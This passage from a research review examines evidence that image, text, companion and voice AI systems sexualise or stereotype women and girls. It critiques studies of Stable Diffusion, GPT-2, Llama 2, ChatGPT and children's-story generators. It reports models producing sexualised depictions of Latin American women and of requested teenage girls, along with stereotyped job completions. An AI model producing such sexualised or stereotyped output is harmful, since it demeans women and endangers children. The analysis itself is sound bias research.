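| Negative | 0.47* | 0.49* | 0.42* |

Prompts describing men with positive adjectives had the highest ratings. Among neutral prompts, those for non-binary people had significantly higher ratings than those for women or men. Averaged over the three kinds of adjective, ratings for non-binary people and men were about the same, and both were higher than those for women.

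Dinkar and colleagues conclude that negative, or "ugly", traits led to more sexual images regardless of gender. Their figures support this for women and men when negative prompts are compared with neutral ones. For non-binary people, images from negative and neutral prompts had almost the same ratings, and for men, positive adjectives raised the ratings at least as much as negative ones.

They interpret the "ugly" result as objectification of people who fall outside conventional beauty. That may be right, but the survey question combined nudity with sexualisation, so a rater could give a high score to a nude that looked like a medical textbook illustration. Every prompt also asked for a full-length photograph. An image model may show more bare skin in order to depict a flabby body or blotchy skin, just as it may show a man shirtless to depict him as "toned". Separate questions about bare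 skin, pose and expression would help to distinguish nudity from sexualisation.

The abstract overstates the result when it says that 22 per cent of the images contained explicit content. That figure is the share of ratings in the upper half of the scale, from 4 to 6, and a clothed person in a suggestive pose could receive a 4. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.57 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

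The ratings also suggest a narrow standard of looks. In 74 per cent of them the person seemed to be between 18 and 34, and in 86.5 per cent the skin tone was one of the three lightest on a six-step scale. Non-binary people described with negative adjectives looked younger than any group of women. The researchers find this troubling because those images also had raised sexual ratings. They did not study images of girls separately.

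The image models also sometimes did not follow their prompts. Dinkar and colleagues noticed that "a woman with narrow lips" tended to produce images of women with fuller lips. This observation was informal, and on the rating scale, images of women described with negative adjectives matched their prompts best. But when an image model does depart from its prompt, it may draw a more conventional face even if the language model's description was accurate.

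### Looks, or only who appears in the picture?

Park and colleagues asked more broadly whether system prompts make the people in generated images less varied. They tested eight image generators, four that process the request with a language model and four that use simpler text encoders. Each generator produced ten images for each of 1,024 prompts, which ranged from bare job titles to the long descriptions written by Qwen2.5. A vision-language model labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in the images.

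The bias score measures how far the pictures are from an even spread across categories. A score of 0 means each category appears equally often, and 1 means all the pictures fall into one category. The score excludes any trait that the prompt specified.

Appearance is one of the four traits, but a high score on it indicates only a lack of variety. A generator that drew every woman in a revealing dress could get the same score as one that drew every woman in a raincoat. The study mainly concerns who appears in the pictures and how uniform they look. It includes some unrequested details of appearance, such as the white women with blonde hair that "a female civil engineer" often led to, but it did not measure whether the pictures sexualised the women.

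Generators with a language model had higher bias scores on average, though the gap was small and depended partly on the judge. When the model InternVL3 judged, SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image scored 0.86 and 0.87, while the four generators without a language model scored between 0.81 and 0.84. When GPT-4o judged, one of those four, FLUX.1 Kontext, scored higher than SANA 1.5. The generators also differ in ways other than text processing, so this comparison can't isolate the language model's effect.

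Removing the system prompt is a cleaner test, because everything else stays the same.

| Generator | Trait | With system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Appearance | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| Qwen-Image | Gender | 0.925 | 0.917 |
| SANA 1.5 | Appearance | 0.823 | 0.811 |
| SANA 1.5 | Gender | 0.906 | 0.916 |

Removing the system prompt barely lowered the appearance score in either generator, and it slightly raised the gender score for SANA 1.5. But it made words such as "he" and "woman" much rarer when Park and colleagues had the language model put its interpretation of a prompt into words. The traits in these written interpretations matched the traits in the pictures 64 per cent of the time. So the system prompt affects the language model's output, but most of the sameness in the pictures remains without it.

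Long descriptions had a larger effect. As judged by InternVL3, the score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.77 with bare job titles to 0.86 with Qwen2.5's descriptions. Part of this increase may come from the design, which used the same description for all ten pictures. If it mentioned a woman in her late twenties, she would appear in all ten. Ten separate descriptions might have varied more. Rewriting prompts can also work against stereotypes, and *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to do this.

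The language model's choice of gender may matter a good deal, because image generators tend to default to men and text generators to women. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that pictures showed men 93 per cent of the time for male-dominated jobs and 68 per cent of the time for jobs without a strong stereotype. Chatbots, however, often made the characters women when they wrote stories and personas about occupations. Having a language model write the prompt could therefore lead to more pictures of women, and its descriptions could also determine what those women look like.

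### When the image model does it alone

The clearest evidence of sexualised pictures comes from a system with no language model to expand the request. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with prompts such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru". They generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts, which covered six continents and 27 countries.

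Ghosh and Caliskan hadn't planned to study sexualisation. But the program replaced some pictures with black squares and a warning that it had detected sexual content, most noticeably for women from Latin America and a few other countries. They then ran the images through a detector that estimates how likely a picture is to belong to each of five categories, including "sexy" (sexually explicit but not pornographic) and "neutral".

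The average "sexy" score was 0.26 for "woman", 0.10 for "person of nonbinary gender" and 0.04 for prompts about men. It was 0.63 for Latin American women and 0.11 for women from the UK, although the paper elsewhere gives the British figure as 0.16. These are some of the scores by country:

| Woman from | "Sexy" | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
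| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The pictures of European and American women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women accentuated the breasts and hips. The prompts were identical apart from the country, and none asked for a body, so this is sexualisation. It is also close to sexual objectification, because a request for a face produced a picture that focused on other parts of the body.

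The scores for Latin American women might have been even higher if the program had not blocked 17 of the 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. But the title's claim about women of colour is too broad. Women from Ethiopia and Japan scored as low as British women, and women from the USA scored higher than women from Egypt. The strong effect is for women from Latin America and Mexico, which matches the written personas that described Latina women as curvy.

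The exact numbers may be unreliable. If the detector's categories are mutually exclusive, their average scores should add up to no more than 1, but for Colombia "sexy" and "neutral" alone add up to 1.24. The detector may also be biased, as Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge, and could rate the same pose as more sexual when the woman looks Latin American. But they also examined the pictures by eye, and a separate filter produced the black squares, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on this detector alone.

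The results for newer image models do not necessarily contradict this finding. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, images of women from neutral prompts had the lowest ratings, but the prompts never named a country, and most of the people pictured had light skin. Images of British women also scored low in 2023. Repeating the prompts about Venezuela and Colombia on a current generator, with and without a language model writing the final prompt, would show whether the problem has gone away and whether the language model makes it better or worse.

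### What women from those countries thought

A detector can't measure how it feels to ask for a picture of someone like yourself and get a sexualised one. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 users of Stable Diffusion, eight of them women. They showed participants 50 pictures for each of two prompts matching their own gender or nationality, and asked them to arrange 20 by how closely the pictures met their expectations. The pictures again came from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

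Three women, from Mexico, Egypt and Venezuela, noticed black squares among the pictures and asked what they were. All three were angry to learn that the program had blocked its own images as too sexual, and angrier to hear that this happened for only a few prompts. The Egyptian woman asked why only certain prompts led to sexualised images. The Mexican woman had just one black square in her set, but pointed out that some of the other pictures showed women topless or in very little clothing.

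Eight of the Venezuelan woman's 50 images were black squares because a filter had removed the most explicit pictures. She was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task. She then objected that some of the women were naked or making flirtatious eyes, and said that women in Venezuela obviously don't walk around like that. Even after filtering, the pictures gave the impression that the prompt was a request for something sexual.

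Ghosh and colleagues classify these pictures as dehumanising. "Sexually objectifying" would be more precise, since the women complained about nakedness and flirtation, not about any suggestion that the people pictured couldn't think or feel. The interviewers' explanation of the black squares probably added to the anger, but the complaints about the visible pictures did not depend on it. The study included only one woman from each of these countries, and Ghosh and colleagues do not present any of them as speaking for her culture.

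The Venezuelan woman also complained that the pictures were too alike, which is a complaint about fungibility. "They all have the same nose!" she said. Ghosh and colleagues checked this by computing how similar each picture was to the others in its set, and took the scores of 0.62 to 0.79 as confirmation. But the pictures for "a person", a prompt that named no gender or country, scored higher, at 0.67 to 0.83, so by this measure the Venezuelan women were no more alike than the people in those pictures. A score for whole pictures could easily miss a repeated feature such as a nose, though.

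## When do models present women as sexually available?

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 often produced "prostitute" when completing a neutral sentence about someone's job. Five years later, UNESCO found that ChatGPT, which has had alignment training, wrote mostly positive or neutral sentences about every group tested. But UNESCO's measure detects contempt better than sexual content, so it can't show how often chatbots still add such content to descriptions without being asked.

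How to judge a sexual description depends on what the user wanted. One user may ask for a sentence about a woman's work and get sexual content anyway. Another may ask for a character with a stereotyped trait and let the model choose the character's gender. Customers who buy a flirtatious companion or voice expect the sexual emphasis, so the question there is what kind of woman the product presents.

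### A neutral sentence about a woman's job

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 complete sentences about women, men, Black people, White people, gay people and straight people. They used five openings about jobs, such as "The woman worked as", and five about reputation, such as "The woman was known for". They generated 500 sentences for each group and each kind of opening. In their first pair of examples, GPT-2 described the man as a car salesman and the woman as a prostitute.

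Three people labelled each of 360 sentences for "regard", meaning whether the sentence leads readers to think well or badly of the group it describes. "XYZ" replaced the group's name so that the name could not sway them. A program trained on these labels then scored the remaining sentences with a little under 80 per cent accuracy. Ordinary sentiment scores, which measure how positive the wording is, are less suitable for sentences about jobs. For example, two popular sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral.

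GPT-2 wrote more negative sentences about women than about men when given sentence openings about jobs, but more about men when the openings were about reputation. Sheng and colleagues mention in a footnote that "prostitute" appeared frequently among the jobs, but they don't report how often it appeared, either overall or for women.

A story about a prostitute need not objectify her, but these sentences are sexualising because the opening allowed any job and GPT-2 produced one in which people pay for sex. Regard doesn't capture this well. It counts a sentence that makes a man a drug dealer and one that makes a woman a prostitute as negative, and would probably count one that says a woman was known for her lovely figure as positive.

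### Where "one in five" comes from

UNESCO's *Challenging systematic prejudices* (2024) tested GPT-2, Meta's Llama 2 and ChatGPT with the same kind of openings. Llama 2 produced sexist and misogynistic content in about 20 per cent of cases. One published example describes a woman as a sex object and a machine for making babies, and another describes a woman as her husband's property. These match instrumentality and ownership on Nussbaum's list almost word for word.

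UNESCO tested the base version of Llama 2, which has had no alignment training and continues whatever text it receives. The 20 per cent figure therefore describes how a model from 2023 finished a few sentence openings, not how often a current assistant gives sexist answers to ordinary questions. It is also unclear what the 20 per cent is a share of, because the executive summary refers to openings that mention a person's gender, while the body of the report refers to openings that mention gender along with sexual identity.

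The openings may have raised the figure. "The woman was regarded as" leads into other people's opinion of a woman, and a history of marriage law could well continue it with the words about her husband's property. A base model has learned from such histories and from feminist essays that describe sexist views to attack them. Sheng and colleagues cut off GPT-2's text after one sentence, which removed anything later that might have shown which kind of text the model was producing.

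The prompt "The woman worked as" is a fairer test because it doesn't ask for an opinion. UNESCO's researchers also used prompts that combined gender and culture with occupation. The models gave men more varied and professional jobs, such as teacher, doctor and driver, and often described women as prostitutes, domestic servants or cooks. UNESCO attributes this pattern to foundation models, its term for models not yet adapted into chatbots. GPT-2 was one of them, so part of this result was already known.

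### How much did alignment training help?

ChatGPT, by contrast, produced positive or neutral content in more than 80 per cent of cases for every group. The Star's news story *International Women's Day* (2024) reports that the version tested was GPT-3.5 and describes it as less biased than the other two models.

These figures don't show how large the improvement was for women, because they measure different things. Llama 2's 20 per cent is a rate of sexist content, and ChatGPT's 80 per cent is a rate of positive or neutral regard. Taken at face value, they are consistent with ChatGPT writing negative sentences about women as often as Llama 2 wrote sexist ones.

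The comparison for gay people uses the same measure throughout. About 70 per cent of Llama 2's sentences about them and 60 per cent of GPT-2's were negative, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of ChatGPT's. Alignment training is a likely reason for the gap, since raters mark down open contempt. But the models also differ in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment training.

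In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) tested eight small, more recent models in German, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. One set of neutral prompts named a woman or a man and asked for a story or the rest of a sentence. The words most typical of men included "football" and "goal", and those most typical of women included "boutique" and "painting". None of the examples they give for women is sexual. A list of typical words can't show how often a model sexualised a character, but these results are very different from GPT-2's. GPT-4's persona of a curvaceous Latina woman came closer to sexualisation, but that prompt had named her ethnicity.

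### Sexual traits and a character of unstated gender

In another part of the German study, Gnadt and colleagues wrote 457 prompts asking for a fictional person with a stereotypical job, hobby or personality, without specifying the person's gender. They then checked whether the model had written about a woman or a man. Some prompts concerned sex or submission, such as a person "who can always have sex" and one who is very passive and submissive.

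The table shows how often the gender matched the stereotype, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. The last column shows how often the models wrote about a woman when the prompt asked only for a fictional person.

| Model | Gender matched the stereotype | Women when the prompt had no stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 93% |
| Mistral Nemo | 63% | 28% |
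| Sauerkraut (Nemo adapted for German) | 64% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with refusals removed | 58% | 38% |
| Occiglot | 60% | 29% |
| EuroLLM | 68% | 70% |

Every model favoured the stereotype, though only moderately. The scores combine all the prompts, from building sites to multitasking, and Gnadt and colleagues don't report separately which gender the models chose for the sexual traits. So the study doesn't show whether a model asked for a submissive person makes that person a woman.

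Such a test would have to allow for how often each model writes about women when the prompt gives no hint of gender, which the last column shows. Claude 3 Haiku did so 93 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of its submissive characters were women, that would be fewer than usual, even though it would look like a stereotype. The test would also have to allow for German grammar. "Die Person" (the person) is grammatically feminine and "der Mensch" (the human being) is masculine, although both can refer to anyone. GPT-4o mini gave its characters the same gender as the noun in 80 per cent of cases.

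Researchers would also need to separate two kinds of sexual trait. A person who can always have sex sounds like someone with a strong appetite, which popular stereotypes attribute to men, while a person who is always available for other people's desires is closer to an object. A model that follows the usual stereotypes could make the first character a man and the second a woman, and a single score for "sexual traits" would hide the difference. In one published example, Mistral Nemo's submissive character has no stated gender, finds it hard to say no and puts other people's wishes first.

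The models seldom refused. Gnadt and colleagues estimate that EuroLLM refused about 4 per cent of all the stereotype prompts, Claude 3 Haiku about 2 per cent and the other models under 1 per cent. Refusals were concentrated among prompts about sex and violence. EuroLLM declined to write about the person who can always have sex and offered to discuss consent and communication instead.

Refusing in this way avoids the subject of sex without correcting a stereotype. A comparison of the ordinary Llama model with a version that had its ability to refuse disabled supports this. The altered version agreed with sexist statements somewhat more often, but its characters matched the stereotypes slightly less often (58 per cent compared with 60). So a model's willingness to refuse is a poor guide to whom it will describe as submissive when it does answer.

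### Artificial wives and girlfriends

Some products invite the user to treat the model as a partner. Replika, a companion chatbot, gained half a million downloads early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and many users have had romantic relationships with their chatbots. *AI Will Always Love You* (Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) quotes a user who said he would berate his artificial girlfriend whenever she tried to speak up. This resembles what Langton called silencing, although the girlfriend is a program.

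Grogan and colleagues wanted to know whether playing a romantic partner makes a model's own associations more stereotyped. They told five versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to adopt the identity of the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner. In the test of submissiveness, the model then received two names, such as Dianne and Eric, and had to match each word on a list with one of them. Some of the words were forceful, such as "command" and "powerful", and others were submissive, such as "timid" and "obedient". The score is:

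> bias = share of Dianne's words that are submissive + share of Eric's words that are forceful − 1

If Dianne gets three submissive words and one forceful one, and Eric gets the reverse, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the word assignments fully match the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and −1 means they fully reverse it. Other versions of the test replaced the names with family roles such as mother and father, or with words such as "attractive" and "ugly".

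Models scored lowest on associating women with submissiveness when they were given a female persona, such as a wife, and highest when they had no persona. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones.

On a second set of words, about abuse and psychological harm, the female personas scored highest in Llama 3 70B. That result is hard to interpret because, in part of the test, the model had to match words such as "attack" and "support" with "ugly" and "attractive". The paper counts pairing violence with "ugly" as correct, but that pairing also raises the bias score.

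Refusals also complicate the results. The personas refused more often than the plain model, even though the researchers had started each answer with "Sure" to discourage this. The scores therefore cover only the prompts that the personas answered.

The bigger limitation is that these tests measure which words a model playing a wife associates with the names Dianne and Eric, not how it responds to its user. The model might match "powerful" with Dianne and still agree to everything the user wants. To find out whether companions present women as sexually available, researchers would need to study their conversations with users and record whether a girlfriend persona ever declines, changes the subject or expresses a wish the user hasn't suggested.

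### Voices for sale

A voice product can present a woman as sexually available through how she sounds, even if her words aren't sexual. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examines voices from ElevenLabs, a company that sells artificial speech. In 2025, almost all the voices in categories such as "seductive" and "sultry" on the company's site were female. It later offered equal numbers of female and male voices in such categories, each with a name like "The midnight enchantress" or "The velvet rogue".

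Ross and colleagues tested whether equal numbers meant equal treatment. They took the most popular female and male voice in each of three categories ("flirt", "flirty" and "temptress") and had the voices read a flirtatious script from the company's site and a neutral passage that speech researchers use for testing. Four other voices, including a news presenter, read only the neutral passage. After each recording, 120 listeners in the United States and Canada chose three adjectives from a list of 36.

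Five of the adjectives were sexual, such as "seductive" and "sensual". With the flirtatious scripts, these made up 57 per cent of the adjectives chosen for the female voices and 46 per cent for the male ones. With the neutral passage, the figures were 36 per cent and 18 per cent. Random choice would produce a sexual adjective about 14 per cent of the time, so the female voices still sounded clearly sexual when reading the neutral passage, while the male voices sounded only slightly so.

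The written prompts that define the voices are a likely explanation. All three prompts for the sexualised women include the word "breathy", and Ross and colleagues suggest that breathiness and sighs affect listeners whatever the text is about. The prompts describe the male voices as "smooth" or "like aged whiskey".

Across all the recordings, listeners chose submissive words such as "timid" more often for female voices, and positive and dominant words more often for male voices. Flirtatious male voices therefore tended to sound in charge. However, several listeners described male voices as threatening or predatory. Listeners also criticised female voices, and one thought a female voice sounded like "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy".

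These results concern three sexualised women and three sexualised men from one company. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between listeners but not between individual voices, so it can't show that other voices would produce the same pattern. The results do show that a company can offer equal numbers of men and women under the same labels and still sell them in different roles.

### Asking for femininity instead of sex

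The results for flirtatious products might reflect how models portray women in general. If so, a model told only to be feminine should become flirtatious too. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) ran a preregistered experiment that bears on this, using the much newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5. They told each model to chat in a style between 0 (very masculine) and 6 (very feminine), without defining either term. Each of 1,060 American adults had five three-minute text chats about sport, relationships, commuting or anything they liked. After each chat, they used the same scale to rate how masculine or feminine their partner seemed.

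The instructions changed how masculine or feminine the partners were rated, though less strongly than their wording implied. Partners told to be "very masculine" got an average rating of 1.76, and those told to be "very feminine" got 4.27. Partners told to be neither got 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint.

In the sample exchanges, the feminine partners wrote longer messages, said "aww" and "oooh", and called people "sweetie" and "darling". Participants described this style as warm and cheerful, or as annoying and infantilising. The masculine partners were brief and direct, which some participants liked and others found rude. The feminine style fits Manne's idea of women as human givers, and Fadaei and colleagues ask whether chatbots that perform femininity this way reproduce familiar demands that women provide care.

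The experiment rated only perceived gender, not sexualisation, and the quoted exchanges are illustrations that can't show how common any behaviour was. An endearment can also be flirtatious or motherly depending on who uses it. The chats left little room for sexual content because they were short, mostly about everyday topics, and with strangers. The experiment shows that current models can express "feminine" as affection, but not whether they would also express it as sexual interest in a longer or more private conversation.

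### Is sexual fiction that adults ask for objectifying?

Sexual content that an adult asks for is not sexualisation. Arguably it isn't objectifying either, because sex doesn't by itself turn a character into a thing. A heroine who makes the first move, says what she likes and changes her mind halfway through is still planning and deciding for herself. Models that avoided the subject would leave women's desire out of fiction, which also ignores their point of view. Ross and colleagues, who are very critical of the voices they studied, accept that new technology can offer women sexual empowerment and give queer and transgender people room to experiment.

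A request for a sex scene specifies very little about the people in it. Suppose a user asks for a love scene between Ruth and Paul Keller and says nothing else about them. If Paul makes every decision and Ruth is merely willing, the model has added her passivity, just as it might add a tight skirt when describing her at work. Listeners heard more submission in the women's flirtatious voices than in the men's, although the labels were the same, which suggests that this can happen.

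Critics in the tradition of MacKinnon and Dworkin could go further and object that Ruth's consent is worthless because the model writes whatever "yes" the user wants. This objection is stronger against artificial companions than against stories. Novelists also write their characters' consent, so it would apply to all erotic fiction, including the kind in which both lovers have minds of their own. A reader watches Ruth choose Paul, whereas an artificial girlfriend always chooses her user, and he pays partly for her constant willingness.

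It is less clear who is harmed. Ross and colleagues point out that a woman who does phone sex work may keep some control over her performance and earn money from it, while it is uncertain whether any woman controls or profits from an artificial temptress. But a man who calls an artificial temptress is not using a real woman, so the harm would have to come through the users. Grogan and colleagues cite experts who fear that men who demean an artificial girlfriend will carry the habit into their relationships with people. That fear is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it.

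For stories, at least, researchers could check the reply directly by asking a model for the same love scenes with the woman's and man's roles swapped. They could then record who initiates, whose wishes the story describes, and what happens when one of them says no.

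## How do models describe girls?

This section treats girls separately for two reasons. Sexual content about a child is never justified, whereas an adult's request can justify it about an adult character. Also, most of the text studies so far concern adults, so their results may not apply to girls.

### What the 2007 report claimed about harm

In a 2007 report, an American Psychological Association task force linked sexualisation with eating disorders, low self-esteem and depression in girls and women. It also argued that sexualisation disrupts concentration and makes it harder for girls to develop a healthy sexuality, and that exposure to sexualised images leads other people to accept narrower stereotypes of women.

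Much of this evidence came from adult women, which is the main weakness. The claim about concentration, for example, drew on the inconclusive swimsuit experiment. In *Bad Girls Rule*, the sociologists Kari Lerum and Shari Dworkin (2009) objected that the task force made harm seem too certain and too uniform, and that it paid too little attention to the sexual agency of girls and women.

Researchers have since studied girls more directly. Wolfe and colleagues cite a study that found a correlation between self-objectification and mental health risks in girls with an average age of 11.6, and a 2020 review suggesting that the risks grow during the teenage years. The size of the harm is still uncertain, but the case against sexualising children doesn't depend on it, because a child cannot consent to being presented sexually.

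### Pictures requested by age and sex

Besides their tests on photographs of women, Wolfe and colleagues tested two image generators in a fourth experiment. Each request stated only an age, from 12 to 18, and a sex. Each generator produced 100 images for every combination of age and sex. An automatic classifier sorted the images into five categories, three of which the researchers counted as sexualised.

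One program was VQGAN-CLIP, an early system that adjusts a picture until CLIP rates it a good match for the text. The classifier flagged up to 73 per cent of its images of girls, and the rate rose with age until 17. The other was Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the rate reached 42 per cent and showed no clear trend with age. The rate for boys never exceeded 9 per cent in either program. With 100 images per request, chance could shift a rate of 73 per cent by about nine points either way, far too little to explain the gap between girls and boys.

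For ethical reasons, the researchers did not look at any images from requests for ages under 18. They could check the classifier only on images for age 18, and two of them independently labelled 200 of those made by VQGAN-CLIP.

| Who judged the images | Female, aged 18: share sexualised | Male, aged 18: share sexualised |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 47% | 3% |
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |

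The classifier missed many images that people considered sexualised, perhaps partly because the researchers' criteria included suggestive images, while the classifier's definitions were about explicit ones. It also missed a larger share of the sexualised male images than of the female ones, which makes the ratio between the sexes look more extreme. Sexualised images were about 16 times as common for the female request as for the male one by the classifier's count, but still seven or eight times as common by the researchers' counts.

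The check has limits because the two raters were members of the research team and could see whether a picture showed a male or a female. VQGAN-CLIP's pictures were also often distorted or cartoonish, which may cause classifier errors that vary with age. The classifier's rate dropped from 73 per cent at 17 to 47 per cent at 18, and the researchers could not explain this without looking at the younger images. The rates for children are therefore rough estimates that nobody has checked by eye.

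People online often call grown women "girls", including in pornography, and call grown men "boys" much less often. The models may have learned part of the difference from this usage. That would help explain the result but not excuse it, because each request stated an age.

### How far do those rates apply today?

Both programs are old (VQGAN-CLIP dates from 2021 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 2022), and even then some developers took more precautions. OpenAI, for example, filtered requests to DALL-E 2 to stop users from deliberately producing sexualised images of minors. Wolfe and colleagues excluded OpenAI's earlier DALL-E from their experiment because they could not examine its safeguards.

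Training data has changed too. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on part of LAION-5B, a collection of nearly six billion captioned pictures from the web. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a December 2023 report by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that the collection included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the organisation behind the collection, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 links removed.

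Removing illegal images was necessary but would not by itself change how a model draws girls, because a model can also learn from legal pictures of adults captioned with the word "girl". Stability AI had already tried to filter adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022. It loosened the filter for version 2.1, which still sexualised women from Latin America in tests by Ghosh and Caliskan.

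None of this gives a rate for current image generators. Outsiders can't easily measure one, because repeating the experiment risks creating illegal images. A developer can run such tests under legal supervision and publish only the rates, as Wolfe and colleagues did for the younger ages.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

The research on text covers much younger children and a much more innocent task. *Once Upon a Bias* had 16 models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. Each request was for a story for either a daughter or a son, and named a storyteller, such as a grandmother or an uncle, and one of 35 countries. The study compared 62,711 stories, matched by model, storyteller and country.

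They counted words from published lists. Agency words concern initiative and control, and communion words concern warmth and care for others. Other lists covered ability, assertiveness, sociability, morality, family and careers. For each list, the basic comparison is:

> G = ln(rate in stories for sons ÷ rate in stories for daughters)

A positive G means the words were more common in stories for sons. The table gives rates per thousand words, and its last column adjusts for differences in model, storyteller and country.

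| Word list | For daughters | For sons | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

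The researchers tested twelve lists, so one or two could have seemed significant by chance. To account for this, they applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. All eight differences in the table remained significant, with corrected p-values of about 0.011. The career difference looks large, but it is based on only 320 words in the whole collection.

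The differences are small, though. A 150-word story contains on average 4.8 agency words for a daughter and 5.2 for a son. A parent would not notice this in one story, but over hundreds of stories a boy will hear somewhat more about daring and somewhat less about kindness than a girl will.

The researchers also combined the two main results by subtracting G for communion from G for agency. The difference, 0.151, means that the ratio of agency words to communion words was about 16 per cent higher for sons. Fifteen models produced enough usable stories to analyse separately. All of them had a higher ratio for sons, and every result except Mistral 7B's survived correction. The pattern has not simply faded as models have improved, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models in the study, had the largest estimate, at 0.402, or a ratio about 49 per cent higher for sons.

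The storyteller's gender did not significantly affect the agency or communion results. It did affect sociability, and this effect remained significant after correction. Sociability words, such as those for friendliness, were more common in stories for daughters regardless of who told them, but the gap was wider when the storyteller was a man.

It is less certain that the word counts reflect how the stories portray their characters. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgements of warmth matched the communion counts fairly well (a correlation of 0.67). The correlations for agency (0.25) and ability (0.04) were not distinguishable from zero. The counts also include words about every character, and the hero of a story for a daughter may be a boy or a rabbit. The study therefore shows that models use different words in stories for daughters and sons, but it is weaker evidence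 that girls in the stories do less.

### Who appears in children's stories?

Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 simple stories for children from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three versions of DeepSeek-R1. Their requests did not mention a child's sex. Some gave no further instructions, while others asked for one, two or six attributes, mostly personality traits that psychologists have linked with stereotypes of men or women, such as assertiveness and empathy. They then counted male and female names, pronouns and other gendered words, and subtracted the female share from the male share.

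When the request included no trait, GPT-4o's score was 0.43, meaning that about 72 per cent of the gendered words were male. Three of the other models had similar scores. Only the smallest model, whose stories people rated worst, used male and female words about equally often. In ChatGPT's stories about professions, by contrast, most main characters were women. A model that favours women in stories about doctors and engineers may therefore still favour male characters in stories for children.

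Adding a single trait reduced the male lead in those four models, though the effect depended on the trait. In GPT-4o's stories, a stereotypically feminine trait lowered the score by 0.21, and a masculine one raised it by 0.10. Across all five models, the shift went in the stereotypical direction about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and larger models followed the stereotypes more closely. Because the score covers the whole story, it doesn't identify which character had the trait, so a story about a bossy boy and three girls would count as mostly female.

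### Do stories for girls dwell on looks?

Unlike these two studies, the smaller *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) measured appearance. The researchers collected 5,531 bedtime stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral between September 2024 and January 2025. The requests came from invented parents of various nationalities, ethnicities and religions, asking for a story for a daughter, a son or a child. Two people listed the main character's attributes in 1,000 stories, and GPT-4o listed them in the rest. The researchers grouped the attributes as physical, emotional, mental, moral or other.

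The paper reports that attributes to do with appearance were 55.26 per cent more common for girls than for boys, a large relative difference, but it doesn't show how this figure was calculated or whether it was tested for significance. Physical attributes made up only 12.7 per cent of the total. If the 55.26 per cent compares shares, physical attributes could, for example, make up 10 per cent of a boy's attributes and 15.5 per cent of a girl's. Most of the attributes given to girls in these stories would then still concern their feelings, thoughts and morals.

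The individual words follow the same pattern. "Hair" was the attribute most closely associated with girls, followed by "black", "gentle" and "imaginative", while boys were associated with "young", "adventurous" and "hero". These associations are weak, with a correlation of 0.11 for "hair". The association between princesses and stories for daughters was stronger in GPT-4o's output (0.27). This may be why 7.8 per cent of daughters' stories had a wealthy setting, compared with 3.4 per cent of sons'.

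Fairy tales written by people show similar patterns. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and Pei, 2022) analysed 624 tales from seven cultures. Events involving female characters often concerned emotion, the household or appearance, such as combing hair, while male characters hunted, fought and judged. A model asked for a bedtime story may be following the conventions of the genre.

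*Biased Tales* found appearance bias, but its published word lists contain no sexual words. It counted traits such as a gentle voice as physical attributes, and some main characters were animals with soft fur. The study didn't check whether details about a girl's looks replaced details about her plans.

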